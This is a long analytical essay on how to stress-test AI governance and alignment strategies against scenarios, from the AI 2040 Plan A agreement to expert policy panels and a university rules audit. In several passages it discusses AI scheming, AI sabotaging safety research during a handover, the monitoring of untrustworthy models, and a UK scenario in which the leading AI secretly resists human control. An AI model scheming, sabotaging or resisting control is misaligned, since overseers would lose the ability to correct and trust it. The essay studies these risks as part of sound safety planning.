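In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

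Friedman reports that the project's individual authors give its plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis the agreement, if adopted, has a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Even at 15%, the chance that the two countries adopt it and it lasts a decade without collapse or serious impairment is about 8%.

That makes the futures in which the deal collapses important, but it is no reason to reject a recommendation. By the time the deal collapsed, the world might have 100 times as many chips. Kokotajlo guesses that this would make AI research about ten times faster, so a failed deal could lead to a more dangerous race than the one it interrupted. The ability to destroy the new data centres is meant to prevent this. Friedman replies that it could also tempt a country to strike first in a crisis. A story in which the deal holds cannot settle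 that disagreement, so the project would need to describe the collapse in as much detail as the success.

### Persuasive stories and irrational governments

The project describes several drawbacks of its method. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and its writer can't comfortably say that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Readers may therefore argue over a detail that doesn't matter, or miss one that the plan depends on. Writers may become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped.

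According to the project, the biggest risk is becoming attached to one scenario, partly because people tend to judge events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. But a story with ten turning points, each 80% likely given those before it, has only an 11% chance of coming true. The project recommends writing several scenarios that start from different conditions, and says that even a one-page story is better than none.

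Some readers of the equilibrium test object that governments don't reliably pursue their own interests. One commenter on the original post cites Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and suggests that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy even if the country's incentives stayed the same. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that politicians follow "a different rationality". If voters are angry at AI companies, a candidate might promise to take over the companies because that is easier to explain than a treaty with China.

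The project allows for some of this. Its writers can show actors failing to serve their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, but should state the reason. Deciding whose interests to use is harder. Chilson's prosecutor behaves rationally, but wants a successful career rather than good AI policy. A writer can treat presidents the same way, by asking what would win the next election as well as what would serve the country. Tabletop exercises, in which people play the different actors, can supply moves that a lone writer would not think of.

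To test a proposed AI pause, an analyst could write the story twice, once with a president who patiently funds verification and once with a president who wants a dramatic announcement before an election. If the second president signs before the inspectors are ready, the plan needs a first stage that is safe without them, such as an agreement to exchange lists of large data centres.

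## Alignment research agendas under short timelines and hard alignment

The value of a pause in AI development depends on the work people do during it, much of which would be alignment research. Researchers disagree about what to study because they disagree about how much time they have and how hard alignment is. Those two questions give a grid of four scenarios. On shorter timelines, AI fully automates AI research within about three years, while on longer ones that takes at least ten. Alignment is easier if researchers can make advanced AI safe by improving existing methods, and harder if they need new ones.

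### Six kinds of work in four futures

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. Fully understanding a model would probably take many years and new methods. This understanding would matter most if alignment is hard, because a model's behaviour might then be a poor guide to its goals. If timelines are short, researchers may only have time to build partial tools, such as a detector for signs of deception.

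Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. For example, two AI systems can argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Researchers can develop scalable oversight with current models, but it relies on AI systems to help find each other's mistakes. If alignment is hard, those systems may mislead the judge instead.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Researchers can build them within months, partly with AI help. If alignment is easier, evaluations reveal faults that developers can fix, but if it is harder, they may at best provide a warning, which helps only if someone acts on it.

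Researchers on theoretical foundations try to define mathematically what it means for an agent to have a goal or accept correction. They assume that current methods will fail and that there is time to replace them. AI can speed up the proofs, but someone still has to judge whether a definition captures the right idea.

Automating alignment research means having AI do most of the work above. This could be very fast once capable AI exists, but it requires a lot of trust in that AI. Governance aims to allow more time for alignment research through treaties, laws and verification technology. It depends more on political will than on alignment science, and is most useful when alignment is hard and timelines would otherwise be short.

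The ratings below are judgements about how much each kind of work could lower the risk of catastrophe. Researchers would dispute several of them.

| Kind of work | Shorter, easier | Shorter, harder | Longer, easier | Longer, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Scalable oversight | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Evaluations | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
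| Theoretical foundations | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Automating alignment research | High | Disputed | Medium | Medium |
| Governance to buy time | Low | High | Low | Medium |

Evaluations come closest to a robust option. Theoretical work does badly in three of the four futures but might be indispensable in the other. Governance is unusual because, if it succeeds, it lengthens timelines. A theorist who is sure that timelines are short is therefore relying on other people to secure a treaty that lengthens them. If a long pause has a 10% chance, theoretical work that needs one has a tenth of the value it would have if the pause were certain.

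### Three levels of difficulty

An early test, Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023), varied only the difficulty of alignment. It describes three cases. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the company might turn to problems such as shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. Towards the easier end of this range, developers could keep improving methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on AI feedback guided by written principles. Towards the harder end, interpretability seems the most promising approach. In the pessimistic case, nobody can solve the problem, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm". If the problem is slightly easier than that, the world might halt AI progress while researchers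 work on it.

Anthropic proposed a portfolio concentrated on the intermediate case, where it expected research to make the most difference. That is a reasonable way to choose research projects, but it works less well for the company's main activity, training frontier models. Anthropic trains them partly so that it can study them, and a company can't hedge by both building a dangerous model and not building it. The document acknowledges the trade-off between access to powerful models and speeding up a dangerous technology, but a portfolio of projects doesn't resolve it.

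The document also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore weak evidence about which scenario is real, and Anthropic says people should assume they may be in a pessimistic one until they have enough evidence otherwise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers an AGI project run by the US government, similarly recommends continuously assessing alignment difficulty and keeping the ability to abandon rapid development.

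### Plans for AI that arrives soon

Other tests fix the timeline instead. Holden Karnofsky used the term "nearcasting" to mean answering strategic questions by assuming that the key events happen very soon, in a world much like today's. Planners then don't have to guess what future AI will be built from. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take precautions before a less careful rival is likely to deploy something similar.

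Acting is risky for Magma because its own AI may be misaligned, but waiting is also risky because of the rival. Karnofsky proposes that Magma train AI systems to be honest and accept correction, use some of them to check others, and use the safest ones for alignment research. If these precautions fail, he thinks Magma should use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. The outcome depends heavily on how cautious the main actors are, whether capabilities jump suddenly, and whether AI systems actually check one another. Karnofsky concludes that the risk is serious but not inevitable.

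In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asks what to tell a company that expects AGI by 2027, will follow any plan it is given, and won't accept a delay of more than three months. The plan can't rely on a breakthrough in alignment, a major treaty or a big new law.

The minimum goals of Hobbhahn's plan are that nobody steals the model's weights and that the first AI to greatly speed up research is not successfully scheming. Scheming means that an AI secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The plan's top layer includes improving evaluations and security, understanding scheming much better, and restricting and monitoring models that might be untrustworthy. Hobbhahn also says developers should keep models' written reasoning readable, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary uses.

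Hobbhahn puts interpretability and scalable oversight in a second layer of priorities. He wants the research to continue, but thinks that on short timelines "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". A stress test should show researchers which work to put second and which assumption that depends on, as this ranking does, so that someone who expects another decade can accept the reasoning and still reverse the order.

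Hobbhahn points out that the plan has a weakness, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning. A commenter, Akash, objected that the plan assumes governments stay out. He outlined an alternative in which people demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, prepare emergency responses, and decide what trailing companies should do if one pulls far ahead. Another reader thought it wrong to suggest that omitting any one measure in the top layer would very likely be catastrophic, and Hobbhahn conceded that "exceeds the risk threshold" would be more accurate.

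In another exchange, one reader was about 80% confident that better algorithms would soon let almost anyone build powerful AI. Another replied that governance would be nearly useless in such a world, so planners should mostly ignore that scenario. The first reader rightly did not want to give up on 80% of cases. If treaties would achieve little in that scenario, that is a reason to look for other work that would help, such as defences against engineered diseases, before writing it off.

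### Plans for different amounts of political will

Hobbhahn's three months is an assumption about how much delay people will tolerate, which Ryan Greenblatt varies across four plans. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plan C, a responsible company leads by one to twelve months and will spend much of that lead on safety. Plan B involves a government willing to extend its country's lead, possibly by sabotaging rivals. Plan A is a strong, enforced international agreement to slow down.

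According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. These figures are guesses, but they can be used to compare agendas. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 38 percentage points, while a technical programme that cut the risk under Plan D by a tenth would reduce it by 4.5. To match that programme, a political campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A by about 12 percentage points, which is a lot when those who proposed it put its chance of happening at 3–15%. Greenblatt's estimates therefore strongly support political will as a goal, but they don't show that the next researcher should leave technical work to pursue it.

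The agreement in *AI 2040* is a version of Plan A. It would include inspections and published research, and would ban rapid, automated acceleration of AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Regulating data centres could delay superhuman AI for less time than intended if somebody finds an algorithm that produces it on modest hardware. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this objection and wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, which is almost the opposite of what the project proposes. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks. The project also includes Plan S, a longer halt, and accepts that it might be better than Plan A. One reader would use the extra decades to enhance human intelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that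 enhancement matters so much, partly because smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four futures and preferred one they call "Off Switch and Halt". *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* says they preferred it because the strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Counting conditions is a useful start, but five likely conditions can be easier to meet than a single unlikely one.

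### Handing alignment research to AI

Automated alignment research is the main hope in most plans for short timelines. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* says that before automation arrives, the main priority should be finding safe ways to delegate research to AI very quickly. Carlsmith notes that OpenAI's former "superalignment" team had the same goal. The team wanted to build an alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run many copies, and use them to align more powerful systems.

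The case for automating alignment research is mostly arithmetic. If AI makes the research ten times faster, a three-month delay yields two and a half years of progress, and a twelve-month lead yields ten years. Human researchers working alone would make only three to twelve months of progress in the same time. Hobbhahn hopes for a larger speedup, with a century of safety research done in less than a year. If alignment needs even five more years of work, only automation has a chance of finishing it in time.

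But much of the speed depends on not checking the work. Suppose people must do a tenth of it themselves, such as reviewing results, at their normal pace. AI that does the rest 100 times faster then speeds up the whole project only about nine times:

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

A twelve-month lead allows about nine years of research if humans review the work and a hundred if they don't. Skipping the review becomes more tempting as the AI gets faster.

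*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a rough plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, treats this as a decision about when to hand over to AI. The plan is written for Plan C. The leading company keeps improving its AI until it could run AI research and safety work if it were trustworthy. The company then pauses general progress and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy and better at safety research. Finally, it deliberately hands the research and strategic decisions over to the AI, leaving it some of the lead to work with.

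Greenblatt and Larsen think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. They expect real companies to do worse, by scaling too fast and gradually letting control pass to AI because people can no longer keep up.

They identify two main ways for the handover to fail. A scheming AI could sabotage the safety research or plant its own goals in the next model, and a company under time pressure might not notice. Even an honest AI could be bad at the research that matters most. Developers can train AI to do well on tasks with checkable answers, but alignment includes conceptual questions that experts disagree on. In a reply about *AI 2040*, an author from the AI Futures Project agreed that making AI competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. Under Plan A, people would at least have many years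 to work with AI of about human ability.

Whether a company can tell that its AI is trustworthy depends on how hard alignment is. In a 2025 proposal on Anthropic's alignment science blog, the developer audits a model during training with several methods at once. If it finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, rewinds the training and tries again, until the model seems well aligned or repeated failures lead it to change plans.

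Retraining a model until it passes its audits works well if most training runs produce a trustworthy model. Suppose four runs in five do, trustworthy models always pass, and audits catch 90% of the others. About 98% of the models that pass are then trustworthy. If only one run in five succeeds, the figure falls to 71%, and if the audits also catch only half of the untrustworthy models, it falls to 33%. Hard alignment probably makes trustworthy models rarer and untrustworthy ones more likely to pass, so retraining until the audits are clean could mostly select for untrustworthy models that the audits miss.

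Supporters have a good answer to part of this, which is that companies don't have to hand everything over to AI at once. They can start with experiments whose results are easy to check, and study models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. AI can also do other work that makes a pause easier, such as verifying an agreement. Carlsmith favours using AI labour in all these ways, but doubts it will help much with a pause if the obstacle is political will.

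If timelines are short and alignment is hard, the strongest reason to automate alignment research is that the technical alternatives look worse. That justifies preparing for automation, but not going faster because a company expects AI to solve alignment, since going faster leaves less time to find out whether the AI can. If alignment looks too hard for a handover to AI, the roadmap's alternatives are drastic. The company could stop scaling and let rivals overtake it, which Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would resist. Or it could try to copy human minds into computers, which they guess would take three to five years of massive effort and call almost hopeless under Plan C.

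### What the 2026 evidence favours

Recent evidence points towards shorter timelines. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact figure.

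Claude is also improving at choosing what to do next, which matters more for automating research than writing code does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal comparison between Claude and human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude did as well as the researchers or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

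It is less clear how much AI has sped up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. Both could be true, because research also has to wait for computing power and experiments. The roadmap's preparation phase ends when AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research. That phase may be over by the staff's estimate, but the company's estimate of overall speed leaves room for doubt. This signpost needs a clearer definition before anyone attaches a trigger to it.

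There is much less evidence about how hard alignment is. In its 2026 report on self-improving AI, Anthropic describes whether alignment can be solved under full self-improvement as "something we are least certain about", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic also warns that rare cases of misalignment could build up until people lose control. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues. Neither view rests on a measurement that separates hard alignment from easy alignment, and the 2023 warning that the two can look the same until late still applies.

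The evidence supports planning for two futures with shorter timelines, one where alignment is easier and one where it is harder, and it favours evaluations, careful preparation for automated research, and governance. Work on interpretability and scalable oversight is easier to justify when it could produce a usable tool within a year or two. Theorists have the weakest case for more funding if only timelines matter, but a field that stopped funding them would have less to offer if a pause came. As a compromise, Hobbhahn suggests spending scarce human time on conceptual work and writing perhaps a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later. This suits the present fairly well, since people still seem to be better than AI at deciding which problems matter.

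### Changes of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is one public example of an organisation that turned away from an agenda because of where it thinks the world is on this grid. Its January 2024 strategy update, quoted by Carlsmith, says that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance human intelligence first and have the enhanced people work on alignment. As Carlsmith understands it, the institute's leaders want a global pause to make time for this.

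The institute is neither an AI developer nor a funder, and the quoted passage rests on a judgement about difficulty rather than a comparison of agendas across scenarios. Anthropic comes closer to a formal test because it published its three cases together with what it would do in each. In 2026 it also said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, but a company can take that policy position without reassigning any researchers. In its 2023 document, it named the failure of its own safety techniques as a signpost for the pessimistic case but set no trigger, so an outsider can't tell how many failures would make Anthropic shrink one programme and expand another.

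## Expert panels and document audits of AI policy

Anthropic published its three cases and its response to each, but didn't ask anyone to score the responses. Policy organisations have asked people to rate government measures against a set of AI futures. A related method checks whether existing rules cover cases where AI does something new.

### Forty measures and seven evaluators

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wanted to find measures that would help Europe whichever way AI develops. It used five scenarios from *The future of AI*, its July 2025 set of stories. The scenarios differ mainly on two questions: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. In Plateau, progress slows, and in Big AI, a few firms dominate. The other three, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff, are named for what happens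 in them.

CFG compiled a longlist of over forty measures, drawn largely from its scenario work and from a report on Europe and AGI that its staff wrote with researchers at RAND and several universities. Seven members of CFG's team then evaluated each measure independently. They scored its urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted scenarios where it would be especially valuable or might backfire. They also said how confident they were in recommending it, and each picked a top ten.

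CFG kept the twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to high confidence and top-ten votes. A measure could therefore be selected partly because the team liked it. The published scorecards leave out the votes and the spread of opinion among the seven, so readers can't tell a unanimous choice from a narrow one.

For each measure, CFG sums up its value in each scenario in a word or phrase. Here are two of the twenty:

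| Measure | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research to harden AI models against misuse | Critical | Less urgent | Essential | Enables cooperative safety work | Highly valuable |
| Special zones with fast permits for AI data centres | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |

CFG considers hardening models (making their safeguards difficult to bypass or remove) critical in Plateau because open models are everywhere, and less urgent in Big AI because few powerful models are open. These reasons are more informative than the adjectives, because readers can dispute the reasons but can't tell exactly how "critical" differs from "essential".

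A one-word rating per scenario also obscures differences within the scenario, since each of CFG's stories has two endings. In one ending of Plateau, companies build good cyber defences and life with AI is fairly calm. In the other, a company releases a powerful open model with new safeguards that are supposed to survive tampering, but a research collective breaks them by December 2027 and a wave of automated hacking follows. Hardening research, which CFG rates "critical", aims to produce this kind of safeguard, yet in CFG's own story the safeguard fails after a few months. This doesn't make the research a bad idea, and CFG concedes that fully preventing misuse of open models may be impossible. But CFG's rating would have been more useful if it had separated the two endings and considered whether safeguards that seem to work might encourage a release that later goes wrong.

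### A hundred ratings and no failures

CFG assessed 20 measures against five scenarios and didn't describe a measure as harmful in any of the 100 combinations. Its least favourable verdicts are phrases such as "less relevant" and "less urgent". This is partly because about half the longlist had already been cut. The result is still surprising, because CFG introduces the exercise by warning that the same intervention can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another.

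CFG flagged a measure as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators saw significant risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future occurs. The flag marked the measure for extra attention but did not remove it. None of the twenty published entries has a flag.

Three out of seven is a demanding threshold for a warning. Suppose each evaluator has a probability q of noticing a real downside, independently of the others. The probability of a flag is

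$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{7}{k} q^k (1-q)^{7-k}$$

If each evaluator has a 25% chance of noticing the downside, the rule flags it only about 24% of the time, although there is an 87% chance that at least one evaluator notices it. Colleagues who share an office and assumptions probably notice and miss many of the same things, so the real figures could be better or worse. A team that wants to find failures would do better to publish every downside that anybody raised.

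CFG's rating of the data-centre zones leaves out a downside. In its discussion of the measure, CFG warns that governments that invest too much in computing power could get poor returns or a political backlash. This seems most likely in the Plateau scenario, yet the rating there is simply "valuable". CFG partly answers this concern by arguing that the zones mostly rely on private money and that companies will build only if they expect customers. The public would then lose less from a mistake, but the rating should still have mentioned the risk.

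The evaluators also rated the measures one at a time, whereas CFG tells governments to adopt them together, because the measures depend on one another and partial adoption risks leaving Europe with fragments that can't compete. CFG acknowledges that its method does not capture these dependencies. They could matter a great deal, since CFG calls unifying Europe's capital markets a prerequisite for later steps but gives it the lowest score for political tractability. A fair test of the package would have included a version in which that reform fails.

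Even the ranking by urgency is inconsistent. The executive summary and the conclusion each name six measures that can't wait, but the conclusion replaces hiring AI experts and hardening models with simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over chip supply chains. Both replacements have only the middle urgency score in the body of the report.

### Measures that Europe already wanted

Many of the twenty measures were European goals before anyone tested them against AI scenarios. Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness had already called for a union of savings and investment. In January 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised an optional EU-wide legal regime for companies, and the list includes a version of that too. By CFG's count, only ten of the measures are specific to AI, and the other ten are cross-sectoral. A sceptic could reasonably suspect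 that the scenarios gave new support to an existing agenda.

CFG answers that weak foundations limit Europe's options however AI develops. This is a good but partial answer. Robustness should favour general capacity, because a government with money and expertise can respond to a future that none of the scenarios described. A government that hires AI experts, for example, could have them negotiate a treaty in the Diplomacy scenario and assess a dangerous model in Takeoff. As a cautionary example, CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years writing a 500-page report on AI. The report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models.

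The reply is weaker for simplifying digital regulation, which changes rules and adds capacity only indirectly. Simplification could remove a requirement that a later government needs. CFG rates the measure as only moderately valuable in the Takeoff scenario, but doesn't consider whether it might do harm there.

A panel could check for this problem by adding a few placebos, which would be worthwhile measures unrelated to AI, such as better railways. If the railways also scored as valuable in all five scenarios, that would show that the panel's scale doesn't distinguish AI policy from good government in general. CFG also used the same scenarios to find candidate measures and to test them, which made good scores more likely. A second set of scenarios, written by people who hadn't seen the longlist, would be a harder test.

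### Three lists that disagree about verification

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They considered five futures for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls but people keep adopting the technology. In the next, AI approaches human ability and society comes to depend on it. The other three involve superintelligence and differ in whether several rivals, a single power or nobody controls it.

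In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies, without scoring them, into "no regrets" actions, which would help in all or several futures, and "necessary bets", which would mainly prevent the worst outcome in one future. They suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the stakes are so high. They therefore reject the usual advice to implement the no regrets actions and only prepare the necessary bets.

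That makes sense for emergency plans and stockpiles, which cost little if nobody needs them, but it can't work for the whole list. One bet for the stalled future is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one for the next future is to set international limits on how much of society AI may automate. A government can draft both policies, but it has to choose which to put into force.

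The discussions also show how much a result can depend on who takes part. The group that imagined China as the only holder of superintelligence identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The group that imagined American control spent part of its time debating whether superintelligence might solve every problem. Participants had a reason to see the two cases differently, since they regarded the United States as an ally. But because different groups discussed the two scenarios, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the scenario and how much from the group.

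The workshop's main recommendation was that governments start preparing now. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 does not address security or military questions, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *Policy Forum Politique* (2026).

A third list, from the Institute for Progress, is *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues set five criteria for American policy on automated AI research and applied the criteria themselves. A measure should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused. The measures that passed include a budget of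 at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre.

These criteria limit only the regret from adopting a measure when the danger never appears. Formal regret also includes what a government loses by doing too little when the danger is real. In the invented licensing table, modest transparency duties had a regret of 60 points in takeoff because strict licensing would have done much better. "Low-cost" would describe the list more accurately, though even that label may not fit all seven areas in every future. One area is extending America's lead over China, and Marsh warned that a larger lead could make the United States less willing to negotiate.

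All three lists include verification technology, but its classification differs. Fist and colleagues call it low-regret. CFG considers it robust but in less immediate demand if AI plateaus. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include technical verification among the bets for futures with superintelligence.

Most of the disagreement is probably about scale. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification, so a few grants would waste little money even if no treaty ever came. A network of secure data centres where rival powers inspect each other's models would cost far more, and that money might be wasted.

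### What a rating is evidence of

A rating is a prediction about cause and effect. When seven people call compute zones "critical" in the Arms Race scenario, they are predicting that Europe would do much worse in that scenario without the zones. Nobody has measured this, and it is very unlikely that anyone will. At most one of CFG's five scenarios will happen in anything like its written form, so the ratings for the other four can never be checked. Even in that one, Europe will either build the zones or not, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened otherwise.

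Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. People who evaluate AI policies may know a great deal about European law and AI systems, but they have had no such practice in predicting what a law does during a takeoff. Adding up their scores doesn't correct errors they share. If everyone on a panel overestimates how quickly Europe can build data centres, a panel of seventy will make the same mistake with more confidence.

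Ratings are much better evidence about the state of an argument. If informed people try hard to find a way a measure could fail and can't, that is some evidence in its favor. If they disagree, their reasons usually point to an assumption that somebody can investigate, such as how long a permit takes or whether safeguards on open models can survive tampering. A panel should therefore publish its dissents and treat the average ratings as the least important part of its results.

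### The British scenarios and their shelf life

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) instead supplies scenarios for other people's tests. It wrote its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023, for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted over 70 experts on these and a related paper. The team chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. It removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

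GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) came out in April 2025. In June 2026 GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it, with six uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely developers and countries share access to it
- how secure and controllable it is
- how much people use it
- how far it displaces workers
- how well countries cooperate

Progress slows in two of the five new stories, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, it accelerates and the leading system secretly resists human control.

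Both sets of scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, because officials couldn't use a scenario that already contained a British AI law to test whether Britain needs one. GO-Science admits that a government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible. The omission makes it harder to test policies that interact. For example, a department testing a retraining scheme won't find the new employment law that another department is drafting in any of the scenarios. Teams can reduce this problem by adding the policies they already expect to every scenario before they start.

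The first set also deliberately left out largely benign futures. This tilts a test towards caution, because expensive precautions are never tested in a world where they are unnecessary. The 2026 set partly corrects this with Augmented Growth, a scenario in which most AI is secure, many new jobs appear and the economy booms.

GO-Science says departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies, but it documents only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 stories and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about them. GO-Science explains how the department built its version but does not name any policy that passed or failed.

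The department's choice of scenarios is questionable. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, which is reasonable given how fast AI has improved, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. But Slow Burn, which it dropped, differs from the others in more than capability. It is the scenario in which public opposition keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare, and a plan for AI in hospitals ought to be tested against that possibility. In Open Frontier, which the department also dropped, attackers generally outpace defenders, and that matters to anyone who holds patient records.

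The need for a new set of scenarios within three years suggests that stress tests go out of date quickly. The first set was about a year and a half old when it was published, and its replacement came out 14 months later. AI changed a great deal between the two. GO-Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

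For the 2026 version of its AI scenarios, GO-Science kept its original uncertainties nearly unchanged, mainly separating job losses from adoption, but it had to rewrite the scenarios themselves. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because GO-Science no longer thought AI likely to disappoint conclusively, and two of the old scenarios were merged into "Take-Off". Scores are not comparable between the two sets, since even the lowest capability score in the 2026 version means AI substantially better than what existed in 2026. A policy that passed in "AI Disappoints" therefore needs to be tested again in "Slow Burn".

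At least in mathematics, the low end of the new set of scenarios was also out of date within months. In its slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights". Later in 2026, Fist and colleagues wrote that AI "now regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in math".

When progress is this uneven, it would be better to give each test a signpost (something to monitor) and a trigger (the point at which to rerun the test) than a fixed review date. For example, a department could monitor what AI can do and rerun its table as soon as AI passes any limit that the slowest scenario sets for 2030. The parts of a table that depend on what AI can't yet do may be out of date once the next model is released, though those that depend on who controls AI might stay valid for years.

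### Where university rules run out

Poudyal's audit of five Western Australian universities, finished in August 2026, avoids some of these problems because it tests text that already exists. Instead of asking experts whether the rules would work, Poudyal asked whether the 133 documents contain certain things. The method gave each of the 75 pairings of a university with a scenario six scores from 0 to 3:

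1. Do the documents recognise the situation?
2. Do they give somebody the authority to decide, with criteria and a process?
3. Are they consistent with one another?
4. Can an affected person follow the procedure?
5. Do they protect the rights at stake?
6. Can the rules adapt?

Fixed rules then turned the scores into a verdict. A case counted as resolved only if it scored 3 on each of recognition, authority, procedure and safeguards, scored at least 2 on consistency, and fell under a rule that prescribed the answer. It could also pass through "structured discretion", where the documents let a named authority decide, if authority and procedure each scored at least 2 and the person could seek review. A case was unresolved if it scored 0 on recognition, procedure or safeguards, or 0 or 1 on authority.

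Overall results were poor once AI acted more independently, but the pattern varied by activity. The table shows how many of the five universities had documents that gave an answer or a usable way to reach one.

| Activity | AI assists | AI does a delegated task | AI acts autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed work | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Representing a student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group work | 4 | 0 | 0 |
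| Research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI that remembers or acts across courses and systems | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Assessed work was unusual in that more universities had a clear answer for AI producing an assignment than for AI helping to draft it, presumably because a ban is easier to write than a rule separating acceptable from unacceptable help. On representation, the policies failed even at the mildest step, in which a student uses AI privately to help with a lecture. The universities had rules on privacy, attendance and appeals, but even together these didn't provide a procedure for a student whose AI attends a class or argues an appeal.

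The documents never directly contradicted one another. Safeguards were missing in 19 cases, the documents failed to recognise the situation in 15, and a person would have reached a procedural dead end in 13. Some cases had more than one of these faults, and every case with any of them also lacked adequate authority. In five more cases, the documents had no outright fault but fell just short of a complete answer.

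The result depends heavily on one threshold in Poudyal's published scoring rules, which count a score of 1 for authority as a failure. All 50 authority failures scored 1 rather than 0, because the documents at least named a role. In 30 of the 50, this was the only outright fault. If Poudyal had counted authority as missing only when the documents named nobody, the number of cases with an outright fault would have fallen from 50 to 20. The other 30 would still have been unresolved, but as near misses.

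The stricter threshold seems right, since a student who reads "consult your faculty" still doesn't know what the faculty will consider or how to challenge its answer. However, the distinction changes what needs fixing. Most of these universities can do without a new AI office, but they need to tell the people they have already named what to base a decision on, what steps to follow, and who can review the result.

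## Exercises and evidence on how regulated actors respond

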